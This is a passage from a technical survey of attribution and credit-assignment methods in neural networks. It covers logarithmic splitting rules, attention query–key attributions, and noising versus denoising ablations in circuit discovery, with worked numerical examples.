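
For 2 × 3 this gives 2.32 and 3.68.

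The proof starts with a product of identical factors, say 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. We can bracket it so that any two neighbours are multiplied directly, and symmetry then gives them equal shares. The shares mustn't depend on the bracketing, so all five factors get a fifth of the credit each. If we bracket the product as 4 × 8, the 4 contains two of the factors and the 8 contains three, so the rule has to give them two fifths and three fifths. A local rule uses only the numbers 4 and 8, so it must divide 4 × 8 this way even when they aren't written as powers of 2.

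The same argument works for any two numbers that are whole powers of a common number, and continuity extends it to other pairs. For example, 2 is the fifth power of about 1.149, and 3.03 is the eighth power, so the rule has to give the 2 in 2 × 3.03 a share of 5/13, or 38.5%. For 2 × 3, the exact share is 38.7%.

Conversely, the logarithmic rule does ignore brackets, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. When the rule splits the credit of an intermediate result, that result's logarithm cancels. For 2 × 3 × 4, the rules compare as follows:

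| Rule | (2 × 3) × 4 | 2 × (3 × 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, two factors at a time | 6, 6, 12 | 12, 6, 6 |
| Proportional | 5.8, 8.6, 9.6 | 3.4, 8.8, 11.8 |
| Logarithmic | 5.2, 8.3, 10.5 | 5.2, 8.3, 10.5 |
| All to the 4 | 0, 0, 24 | 0, 0, 24 |
| Shapley value | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 |

The last two rows are consistent with the theorem. Giving everything to the 4 violates symmetry, and the Shapley value isn't local, since it needs the full list of factors.

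The restriction to factors above 1 is severe for neural networks. Zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm, so the rule doesn't cover them. When two positive factors multiply to exactly 1, as 0.5 and 2 do, their logarithms cancel and the formula divides by zero. Close to that point the shares become very large. For example, 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05 splits into about −14.9 and 16. Many gates lie between 0 and 1, where the logarithm is negative. A gate of 0.5 and a signal of 8 produce 4, and the rule gives −2 to the gate and 6 to the signal. The negative share is at least interpretable, since a gate of 0.5 lets through less than a gate of 1 would. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and don't use the rule for their own networks.

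Even where the logarithmic rule works, its split depends on units, so it can change when the weights store the same function differently. Suppose a query of 12 and a key of 15 give a score of 180, which the rule splits into 86 and 94. Multiplying the query matrix by 10 and dividing the key matrix by 10 leaves every score unchanged, but the factors become 120 and 1.5, and the split becomes 166 and 14. The even split doesn't depend on units, but it does depend on how the factors are bracketed. No local symmetric rule avoids both problems, because by the theorem only the logarithmic rule is unaffected by bracketing, and it depends on units.

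### Logarithms in energy economics

Economists have divided changes in products by logarithms for decades. A country's carbon emissions, for instance, depend on a product of factors such as emissions per unit of output and the size of the economy, and analysts want to know how much each factor contributed to a change between two years. The *logarithmic mean Divisia index* (LMDI) gives factor g the credit

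(y − y′) / (ln y − ln y′) × ln(g / g′)

where y is the new total, and y′ and g′ are the old values. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so its change has no interaction to divide. The first part of the formula, the logarithmic mean of y and y′, converts the result back into the original units. *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) reports that an earlier comparison of methods found it the preferred one.

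If both old values are 1, the index divides credit in the same proportions as the rule of Xiong and colleagues. In the running example, the index gives 1.93 to the gate and 3.07 to the signal, which add up to the change of 5. The main difference is that the index has an explicit baseline, while their rule divides the whole output.

Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, apply the index to errors in loan loss forecasts. They introduce the problem with a sales forecast that predicts a price of 2 and a volume of 16. The actual figures are 1 and 10, so the forecast overestimates sales by 22. Correcting the price first assigns 16 of this error to price and 6 to volume, while correcting the volume first assigns 10 to price and 12 to volume. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives 13 and 9, while the index gives 13.1 and 8.9. Mei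 and Lin explain that the two methods are related because the index amounts to computing Shapley values for the logarithm of the product and then rescaling them.

de Boer (2018), in *Energy and environmental studies*, also found very similar results when dividing a change in Dutch emissions among five factors by the index and by averaging over all orders. The agreement is probably better there than it would be in a neural network, since most economic quantities are positive and often change only moderately from one period to the next.

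Zeros and sign changes are a problem in economics too. The usual fix for a zero is to replace it with a tiny positive number, such as 10⁻¹⁵. Doing this to both baselines in the running example gives 2.98 and 3.02, almost an even split. But if only the gate starts near zero and the signal starts at 1, the gate gets 5.8 of the 6 units, against 4 under the Shapley value. For quantities that change sign, de Boer recommends averaging over orders instead. In the emissions data, the change in stocks was sometimes negative, as activations in a language model routinely are, and de Boer had to spread it over other categories before using logarithms.

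### When one factor only rescales the other

Xiong and colleagues chose the all-to-signal rule for their own networks. These are hyperbolic networks, which represent data in a curved space where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits tree-like hierarchies. Many of their layers multiply a whole vector by one number that depends only on the vector's length:

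y = α(‖x‖) × x

This changes the length of the vector without rotating it. The space also has two common coordinate systems, and a program can get the same result by rescaling once in the first system or twice if it goes through the second.

They compared the all-to-signal rule with a form of the even split. It leaves half of the credit on the coordinates that earned it and gives half to the scale factor, which passes it back to the coordinates in proportion to their squares. In one test the input was (0.2, 0.3, −0.1) and the output was the first coordinate after rescaling, 0.210:

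| Rule | One rescaling | Two rescalings |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.135, 0.068, 0.008 | 0.098, 0.101, 0.011 |
| All to signal | 0.210, 0, 0 | 0.210, 0, 0 |

Under the even split, the second coordinate gets more credit than the first only because the program computes the same function in a more roundabout way. The second coordinate affects the output slightly, through the length of the vector. Setting it to zero lowers the output by about 0.007, so a credit of zero is much closer to its effect than 0.068 or 0.101.

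Their argument for the rule is more general than this test. It covers all rules that leave a fixed fraction of the credit on the signal and return the rest by squares. If the fraction is one half, two rescalings leave only a quarter on the signal. Only fractions of 0 and 1 stay the same under repetition. To exclude 0, they also require relevance to pass through unaltered as the curved space becomes flat, because the scale factor then approaches 1 and the layer does nothing. Only the all-to-signal rule meets both requirements, though it is unique only within this family, and the signal must be identified in advance.

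### Which products in a transformer qualify?

The argument relies on the fact that the scale factor is one number for the whole vector and depends only on that vector.

| Product | One number for the whole vector? | Depends only on that vector? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation scale × vector | yes | yes |
| Attention weight × value | yes | no |
| Router weight × expert output | yes | no |
| Gate × signal in an MLP | no | no |

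RMS normalisation divides a vector by a multiple of its length, so normalising twice gives the same result as normalising once, apart from the effects of the learned constants and the tiny ε. A rule that halves the credit at each normalisation would therefore assign different credit to two versions of the same function. Current methods already treat the normalisation factor as a constant.

The all-to-signal rule has a drawback even here. In the earlier example, x = (3, 4), the first normalised coordinate was 0.85, and removing the 4 raised it to 1.41. The 4 therefore lowers that coordinate, but the rule gives it zero credit. The even split with squares does worse, giving the 4 a positive credit of 0.27.

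Attention weights meet only the first condition. Each weight multiplies a whole value vector by one number, which resembles rescaling at any single position. But the output adds up the weighted values from many positions, so the weights determine the mixture. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on values of 4 and 12, the output is 6, and swapping the weights makes it 10. Credit for an attention weight can also go to a token other than the one that supplied the value, whereas in the hyperbolic case credit for the scale factor can only return to the vector it came from.

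Freezing attention therefore needs a different justification, unless the attention pattern hardly changes with the input. Some new methods still freeze attention, including DAVE, a 2026 method for image transformers described in *Playing the network backward* (2026).

MLP gates fit the argument least well. Each coordinate has its own gate, so the gates can change a vector's direction as well as its length. For example, gates of 2 and 0 turn the signal (3, 3) into (6, 0).

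*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies the all-to-signal rule to an image network in which one branch gates another, coordinate by coordinate. It gives the same reason that Arras and colleagues gave for LSTMs, that the relevance of the product already reflects the gate's effect. That is true of the total relevance, but at this product the rule gives the gating branch no credit for controlling which parts of the signal get through.

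## In attention, does credit go to where the model looks or to what it reads?

In an attention head, separate sets of learned weights produce the gate and the signal. The *query–key circuit* produces the attention weights, which together form the *attention pattern*. The *output–value circuit* computes the values and passes their weighted sum through one more matrix into the current position's vector. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues summarize the two circuits with the questions "where is information moving to/from?" and "what information is being moved?"

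Credit can go to either circuit. The earlier head has attention scores of 1.10 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Its values are 4 and 12, so its output is 6. Suppose one component supplies the part of the first position's key that produces the 1.10, and adds nothing to either value. Without that component, both scores are 0, the weights are equal and the output is 8. The component lowers the output by 2, but a rule that freezes attention gives it no credit.

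### Why attribution graphs freeze the pattern

CP-LRP freezes the attention pattern, and so do many *attribution graphs*, which trace how a model computes one output. The nodes are *features*, which are directions in the model's internal vectors found by a separately trained network. People can label many of them, for instance as "names of aunts and uncles". Each edge has a number that measures the effect of one feature on a later one. Anthropic built its early graphs with *transcoders*, networks that imitate an MLP layer using only a few active features at a time.

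A transcoder works at a single token position, so effects between positions must pass through attention. Freezing the attention pattern makes these effects linear, because attention is then a sum of values with fixed weights, and there is no synergy to divide. If the weights can also change, a feature's effect depends on everything else that shapes the attention scores.

Some recent methods still freeze attention for this reason. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces circuits in image-generation models. It holds the attention weights and the normalisation scale at their actual values and replaces the MLPs with transcoders plus an error term. Before pruning, the attributions add up exactly to the target feature's input, apart from a constant.

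Freezing an attention weight amounts to setting its baseline to its actual value. The graph then explains what a head passed on, given where it attended, but not why it attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, concede that this gap made Anthropic's earlier graphs useless for many prompts. Each edge in those graphs also summed the effects of all heads, so a reader couldn't tell which heads had contributed to it.

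Jermyn and colleagues had already tried *multitoken transcoders*, whose features learn what information moves and which mix of heads moves it. But these features take the attention pattern from the original model, so they can't explain how it forms. In the same experiments, features trained without regard to how heads move information were generally harder to interpret, which is some evidence that the two circuits are coupled. The model may therefore separate "where" from "what" less cleanly than the formula suggests.

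### Expanding the score into pairs of features

Before softmax, an attention score is a product, so we can expand it into a table of pairs, as with bilinear layers. Kamath and colleagues train *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features, on the running state at each layer. The vectors at the query and key positions each become a sum of features, a bias and a leftover error. Multiplying the two sums gives

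score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W fⱼ) + terms with biases and errors

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query position, bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the key position, fᵢ and fⱼ are their directions, and W combines the query and key matrices. Kamath and colleagues call the terms *QK attributions*. Together they add up to the score.

Suppose the query position has an "about to name an aunt" feature with a strength of 2, the key position has a "name of an aunt" feature with a strength of 3, and W links the two with a factor of 0.5. The pair contributes 3 to the score. If the query's bias and an "any name" feature contribute another 1, the score is 4. Removing either aunt feature lowers the score by 3, and the method credits that 3 to the pair without dividing it between query and key. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same expansion but studies the linking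 factors themselves. They depend only on the weights, so a researcher can compute them without running a prompt.

A model has QK attributions for every head and every pair of positions, far too many to read. Kamath and colleagues therefore also compute how much of each edge each head carries, its *head loading*:

aₛ aₜ × (fₜ · Oₕ Vₕ fₛ) × (head h's attention weight between the two positions)

Here s and t are the source and target features, and Vₕ and Oₕ are the head's value and output matrices. Suppose two heads would each pass on 5 units at full attention. If their attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, their loadings are 4.5 and 0.5. A reader can then look up the QK attributions for the heads with large loadings.

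The calculation requires each edge to cross only one attention layer. An effect that crosses five layers with ten heads each, and can also skip any layer, has 11⁵ = 161,051 possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this many routes by placing features at every layer, so that each edge connects neighbouring layers. But effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only near the prompt under study.

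The loading formula still treats the attention weight as a constant. The method explains the attention score separately from the graph, in different units. For example, a pair of features may add 3 to a score while another feature contributes 4.5 units along an edge. The method provides no way to convert between these quantities, so it doesn't divide credit for the output between where the model looks and what it reads.

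### Prompts where the explanation changed

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and then continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The earlier graph had a strong edge from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to the output. That edge is correct, but it would look much the same no matter why the heads attended to that token.

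The QK attributions showed that the relevant heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. They also showed that the more specific label comes from earlier heads. These heads attend from "Sally" back to "Aunt", because a "first name" feature in the query matches a "title preceding name" feature in the key, and they copy the information that this is an aunt's name. So the first "Aunt" helps to select "Sally", even though the later heads copy only the word "Sally".

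To test this account, they chose the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the "Sally" token, but only where these heads compute their keys, a route that gets no credit when attribution freezes attention patterns. The values didn't change, so the information needed to produce "Sally" was still there, but the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. When they also froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads, presumably because other heads otherwise compensate.

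A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why it matters that the method reports pairs of features. The final "Mary" has two independent links to the earlier "Sue". One link pairs a "Mary" feature in the query with a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and the other pairs an aunt-or-uncle feature in the query with one in the key. The cross terms between the two pairs are weak. A list of single features would include all four but not show which ones work together.

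In another prompt, the model has to choose the year in which World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The earlier graph credited "B" features on the "B" token, which led directly to the output "B". That graph doesn't show why the model didn't choose A or C. The QK attributions instead traced the choice to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. These features interact with the query's bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers by default, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

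Kamath and colleagues then weakened the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens and, in further runs, added them to option A or C. The model's answer changed as the proposed mechanism predicts. This brings credit a step closer to the model's reasoning, but the researchers couldn't establish how the model works out that 1945 is correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

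The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to retrieve the color of bananas and then compare it with the color in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence that it does. In the graphs for both prompts, the features that led to the answer received strong input from features on the "banana" token. Those "banana" features differed between the prompts only in ways that didn't explain the different answers.

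Different attention heads carried the edge in the two cases, a group called concordance heads in the yellow case and a group called discordance heads in the red case. A "yellow" feature in the query together with "banana" features in the key raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores. A "red" feature does the reverse. Both groups read similar content from "banana", but the concordance heads turn it into a signal that the statement is plausible, while the discordance heads turn it into a signal that something doesn't fit.

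Starting from the yellow prompt, they strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No". Scaling the output of one such head was enough to flip an answer. The same heads also seem to check sums, such as whether 18 + 5 is 23. These results are perhaps the clearest case against relying on frozen edges alone, since a list of source features barely distinguishes a true statement from a false one.

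Query features can also determine what a head does with a word. The model completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). When Kamath and colleagues suppressed "opposite" features in the queries, the model predicted synonyms of "petit" instead.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed the attention pattern directly in three open models. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, they added a concept vector to the model's internal state at one of ten positions and asked the model which position they had changed. In each model, one or two attention heads in a single layer help select the position it reports. When they redirected these heads' attention to a different position, that position became the most frequent answer in all three models, averaged over the ways they labelled the positions. The effect was weakest in Gemma 3 12B.

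### One prompt or the whole head

Explanations based on single prompts can be accurate but too narrow. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head that helps select multiple-choice answers, this time on ordinary text. None of the texts on which the head was most active was a multiple-choice question. In the examples studied, its output–value circuit copied whatever the attended token stored. Its query–key circuit matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where such content was about to appear. Choosing the correct answer is probably one instance of this general behavior.

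In a poem, another head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query has a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key has one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The output–value circuit just copies the line break. All of the rhyme matching happens in the query–key circuit, so an explanation that freezes the attention pattern would show only that the head copied a line break.

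QK attributions can also fail to show the limits of a mechanism. The model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and an early head attends from the second piece to the first. The attributions on individual examples paired features for the two pieces, a pattern that would fit any year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

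In a final example, from a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a". The largest QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambian features at the position of "a". Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Crediting the word "a" with attracting the attention would be a mistake, because the relevant feature at its position came from another word.

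### Positions compete in softmax

Kamath and colleagues' main stated limit is that QK attributions explain scores, while the attention pattern depends on how the scores at different positions compare. Adding 5 to both scores in the opening example, making them 6.10 and 5, leaves the weights at 0.75 and 0.25. A pair of features that adds 5 everywhere would therefore top the list of attributions at each position without affecting the pattern. A pair that lowers a competing position's score can change the pattern a great deal, but it appears in that position's list. Kamath and colleagues can compute those lists, but they have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory terms.

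Differentiating softmax, as AttnLRP does, takes competition into account. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sends credit to queries and keys in this way. In the notation of the opening example, the output changes with score j at the rate

αⱼ × (vⱼ − o)

where αⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ the value and o the output. The rates are 0.75 × (4 − 6) = −1.5 for the first score and 0.25 × (12 − 6) = 1.5 for the second. They cancel, so anything that raises both scores equally gets no credit. The formula also shows that credit for the pattern depends on the values. If both values were 6, the pattern wouldn't matter and both rates would be zero.

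Gradients understate a score's effect when one position has almost all of the attention. If the scores are 10 and 0, the first weight is 0.99995 and the output is almost exactly 4. Multiplying the first score by its gradient gives a credit of about −0.004. But removing the score would raise the output from 4 to 8, so its effect is −4. Integrated gradients was designed to fix this problem, which arises because the function is nearly flat around the input.

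*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) applies that fix to attention. Its method, ACC++, improves on *attention-causal communication* (ACC), a method for finding the upstream components a head needed in order to attend to a given token. ACC replaced softmax with a linear measure, the position's score minus the average of the other positions' scores. This measure can mislead when one of the other positions already gets almost no attention. Suppose the chosen position scores 5 and the others score 4.9 and 0. A component that lowers the last score to −20 raises the linear measure by 10, but the attention weight only rises from 0.523 to 0.525.

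ACC++ works on one head and one pair of tokens at a time:

1. It writes the vector at the query or key position as the sum of what earlier components wrote.
2. It splits the head's combined query–key matrix into paired directions, using singular value decomposition, and treats each component's output along each direction as a candidate cause.
3. It scores the candidates by applying integrated gradients to the actual attention weight.
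4. It removes the highest-scoring candidates one by one, recomputing the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges in the graph.

Franco and colleagues tested this on *indirect object identification*, a standard task in which the model completes a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". In Gemma 2 2B, the average graph shrank from 7,086 edges under ACC to 215, and in GPT-2 small from 639 to 154. The smaller graphs still met their criterion for causing attention, which suggests that many of ACC's edges were artefacts of the linear stand-in or of the coarser way ACC chose its candidates. The criterion depends on a chosen threshold, though, and removing candidates greedily doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set.

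ACC++ starts from components that directly affect the output and then traces only the causes of attention, so every edge leads into a query or a key. This is nearly the reverse of frozen attention, because the trace can omit a component that supplies the copied content but doesn't influence where any head attends.

### Other ways to divide the score

Several other methods also expand the product of query and key, but choose different pieces. The four-term split in *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) is the earlier decomposition into main effects and synergy, with averages as baselines. It writes each query and key as the average for its position plus whatever is specific to the text. Take a query of 3 with an average of 2, and keys of 4 and 2 at positions A and B, both with an average of 1:

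| Term | Score at A | Score at B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average query × average key | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average query × specific key | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Specific query × average key | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Specific query × specific key | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between positions' scores. Two thirds of the preference for A comes from a key that attracts attention whatever the query is, and one third comes from this particular query matching this key. In real models the average–average term usually varies with position, and captures patterns such as attention to the last few tokens. The third term mostly disappears, as it does here. The paper then uses *crosscoders* (feature-finding networks that cover several layers at once) to expand the last term into pairs of features, and finds that few pairs interact strongly. It leaves the output–value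 circuit for later work.

Lee and colleagues instead start from a feature that the researcher specifies. For each query, they collect keys that match it in that feature and keys that don't, keeping everything else the same. They multiply each query coordinate by each key coordinate, average the products over the matching pairs, and subtract the average over the mismatched pairs, which gives a table of differences. If the feature is +1 or −1 on each side, its product averages +1 for matches and −1 for mismatches, a difference of 2, while the contributions of other features cancel. A singular value decomposition of the table gives the directions that carry the feature in the queries and in the keys.

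The method was tested on small attention heads trained on artificial data with two known features. Swapping the parts of two keys that carried both features moved all the attention from one token to the other, while swapping random parts of the same size had much less effect. The method recovered the features' dimensions correctly as long as the head had room for both. When it didn't, the head stored them in overlapping directions, and the method could no longer separate them cleanly. Because the researcher defines the features, the method can miss the units that the model uses, but it does show how much of a score the chosen features leave unexplained.

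Credit can also be divided among parts of the weights instead of parts of the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides each weight matrix of a small four-layer language model into simple subcomponents, few of which matter on any one input. Each attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. Most subcomponents span several heads. For example, one pair produces attention to recent tokens in many heads of the same layer. Removing that pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced such attention in every head that had much of it, while removing other query subcomponents had hardly any effect. Crediting a single "previous-token head" would therefore miss part of the mechanism.

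Bushnaq and colleagues trace whole circuits using gradients that also flow through the keys. In "The princess lost her crown", the model predicts "her" partly because a layer 3 attention output carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost". The largest attributions to that output come from a value subcomponent that carries the information and a key subcomponent that is important on almost every token. Both get credit, but only the value subcomponent distinguishes a princess from a prince, while the key subcomponent is part of a general mechanism for attending to the previous word. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that gradients can mislead where softmax is saturated.

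### Sharing credit among query, key and value

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) puts credit for where a head looks and what it reads into one set of credits, so it needs a rule for dividing credit between them. Its method, UNPACK, passes credit backward through attention and MLP layers after a single run of the model, without gradients or interventions. It first divides a head's credit among the positions the head attended to. In one version, all the credit at a position then goes to the components that wrote its key. Another version splits that credit equally among the components behind the query, those behind the key and those behind the value.

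They ran both versions in GPT-2 small on 100 sentences of the Alice-and-Bob type. Their preferred variant also weights each position by how well its value matches the head's output. With that weighting, "Alice" received the most credit of any token in 97% of sentences under equal thirds, but in only 21% under key-only credit. Without it, the figures were 64% and 2%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to missing information rather than to sensitivity to design choices, since key-only credit ignores two of the three routes. This is a convincing criticism of key-only credit, but it doesn't support equal thirds in particular. They tested no other weights, and none of their six versions gave all the credit to values, as frozen attention does. The answer in this task is a word the model can copy from the prompt, so value-only credit might well have ranked "Alice" first too. AttnLRP would give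 the value half the credit and the query and key a quarter each, and the experiment doesn't show whether that split is better or worse than equal thirds.

Another of their tests was less sensitive to the choice. They traced the credit for the wrong answer, "Bob". The second mention of "Bob" should get less than the first, because it triggers a known mechanism that suppresses the repeated name. It did get less under both conventions, but the gap was wider with equal thirds (22% for the first mention and 7% for the second) than with key-only credit (16% and 8%).

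The methods differ most in how they treat the pattern:

| Method | Treatment of the attention pattern | Can queries and keys get credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder graphs, including Mazur and colleagues | frozen | no |
| Multitoken transcoders (Jermyn and colleagues) | inherited from the model | no |
| QK attributions (Kamath and colleagues) | frozen in the graph, with scores explained separately | yes, but only beside the graph |
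| Contrastive covariances (Lee and colleagues) | explains scores before softmax | yes |
| Four-term split | explains scores before softmax | yes |
| *Layer-wise Target Propagation* | differentiates softmax | yes |
| ACC++ (Franco and colleagues) | recomputes softmax after each removal | yes, and only they can |
| Weight subcomponents (Bushnaq and colleagues) | explains scores as pairs, and uses gradients for circuits | yes |
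| UNPACK (Chen and colleagues) | divides credit by contributions to the scores | yes, with fixed shares |

The method that did most to show the drawbacks of freezing attention patterns therefore still freezes them. In the graphs of Kamath and colleagues, a feature that acts only through keys has no edge for that effect. A reader who prunes the graph to its strongest edges will lose the feature, and can recover it only by opening the list of feature pairs for the right head and two positions.

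## What do ablations say about components that need or replace each other?

Ablation changes part of the model and measures what happens to the output, which doesn't require dividing credit. But a researcher who reads the results as credit still needs conventions for which run to start from, whether to change components one at a time or together, and which replacement values to use.

*Noising* starts from a run on a normal (clean) prompt and replaces a component's value with its value on a corrupted prompt. *Denoising* starts from a run on the corrupted prompt and restores the component's clean value. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

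The two tests agree only when components add. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, build a toy model in which two attention heads, A and B, feed one node. In the AND version the node needs both heads, and in the OR version either head is enough. If corrupting a head means switching it off, the results are:

| Structure | Both on | Only A on | Only B on | Both off | Noising credit (A, B) | Denoising credit (A, B) |
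|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Additive | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 1.5 |

Removing one head at a time gives each head in the AND pair full credit but gives the heads in the OR pair none, even though the output depends entirely on those two heads.

Denoising measures a component's main effect, and noising measures the main effect plus the synergy. The synergy is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the additive pair. With zero baselines, the running example g × v = 6 is an AND structure, so noising gives each factor 6 and denoising gives each 0. For two components, the Shapley value is the average of the two tests, so every head in the AND and OR pairs gets a credit of 0.5. These credits cannot be used to predict whether removing one head would stop the behaviour.

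Denoising also tends to favour late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the two words together raises the score of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already includes the effect of everything before it.

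### One circuit, two rankings

In a real model, we can treat the rest of the network as a component's partner. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the noising effect then equals the denoising effect plus an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. They ran both tests on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model has to name Alice after reading that Bob gave someone a drink. Their corrupted prompts used three different names, so no name appeared twice. They measured changes in the margin, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

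Head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) is a *name mover*, which copies the answer to the output. Restoring it in a corrupted run (denoising) raises the margin by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does. Corrupting it in a clean run (noising) lowers the margin by only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth. Nine other heads help detect the repeated name. All nine rank in the top 26 (the size of the published circuit for this task) under noising. Only one does under denoising, because restoring a single detector has little effect while the heads it works with still process a prompt with no repeated name.

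Over all heads, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.509 on this task. It fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task about comparing years. So two researchers who use the same prompts and replacement values can get nearly unrelated rankings of the heads because they start from different runs.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed heads and groups of heads together to find which components a head needs or replaces, because its interaction with the rest of the model doesn't identify them. Four heads that normally steer the model away from the repeated name each mattered less when any of the nine detectors was removed, which is the AND pattern. Redundancy was harder to recognise. Four of the known backup heads showed the negative interaction that an OR structure would produce, but removing the name movers changed the effect of three of them by at most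 0.02. Another backup, L10H2, interacted little with the model as a whole, yet its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed.

When large groups of heads interact, removing more heads can lower the margin less. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact (removing only them lowered the margin by 1.44), but they push the model toward the wrong name once the circuit is gone.

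### Searching for both kinds of structure

Most automatic searches for circuits use noising, so they have trouble with OR structures. ACDC, the method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), tests connections (edges) one at a time and permanently deletes those that barely affect the output. Given an OR pair, it deletes whichever edge it tests first, because the other edge is enough to maintain the output. It then keeps the second edge, because nothing is left to replace it. The order of testing therefore determines which edge gets all the credit. The gradient-based method EAP scores each edge with all the others in place, so it misses both.

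Chen, Yang and colleagues run noising and denoising in parallel and add up the two effects. In ACDC, for example, they keep an edge if its combined effect exceeds a threshold. To classify edges, they find one circuit by noising and another by denoising, with the same number of edges in each. Edges found only by noising count as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges in both circuits as additive, or "ADDER".

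The labels were tested by removing one or two edges leading into the same node. Removing a second AND edge made little further difference, removing only one OR edge had little effect, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

They tested the combined search in GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. They used the Alice-and-Bob task, a year-comparison task ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the correct continuation is a number above 17) and a grammar task about words such as "themselves". The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 edges.

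The combined search improved *completeness*, the extent to which a circuit contains all the paths that matter. Removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, and the difference was largest for EAP. The circuits also varied less between random seeds. On the Alice-and-Bob task with 1,000-edge circuits, two circuits differed on average by about 90 fewer edges for EdgePruning, 22 fewer for ACDC and 5 fewer for EAP.

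The circuits were not clearly better at reproducing the model's behaviour on their own. Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say their contribution is mostly theoretical. Their theory also predicts this result, since a circuit needs only one edge from each OR structure to reproduce a behaviour. Eliminating the behaviour requires finding all the OR edges but only one edge from each AND structure.

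The proportions of the three types depended on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. EAP found far fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning found few OR or AND edges, so most of its edges were ADDER. These differences probably reflect the search methods more than GPT-2 itself. The labels also depend on the credit threshold a search uses. With baselines of 1 for both factors, noising gives the gate in 2 × 3 a credit of 3 and denoising gives it 1. A threshold of 2 would make it an AND edge, and a threshold of 0.5 an ADDER edge.

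The labels seem to reflect real structure in the circuit. OR structures mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads (which continue repeated patterns) feeding one later head, while AND structures mostly joined heads with different functions. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since reused the combined method.

### Redundancy inside one attention head

A single attention head can also contain an OR structure, which Edin and colleagues call *attention self-repair*. Suppose three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If we ablate the first position's attention score, softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Ablating only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Ablating both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

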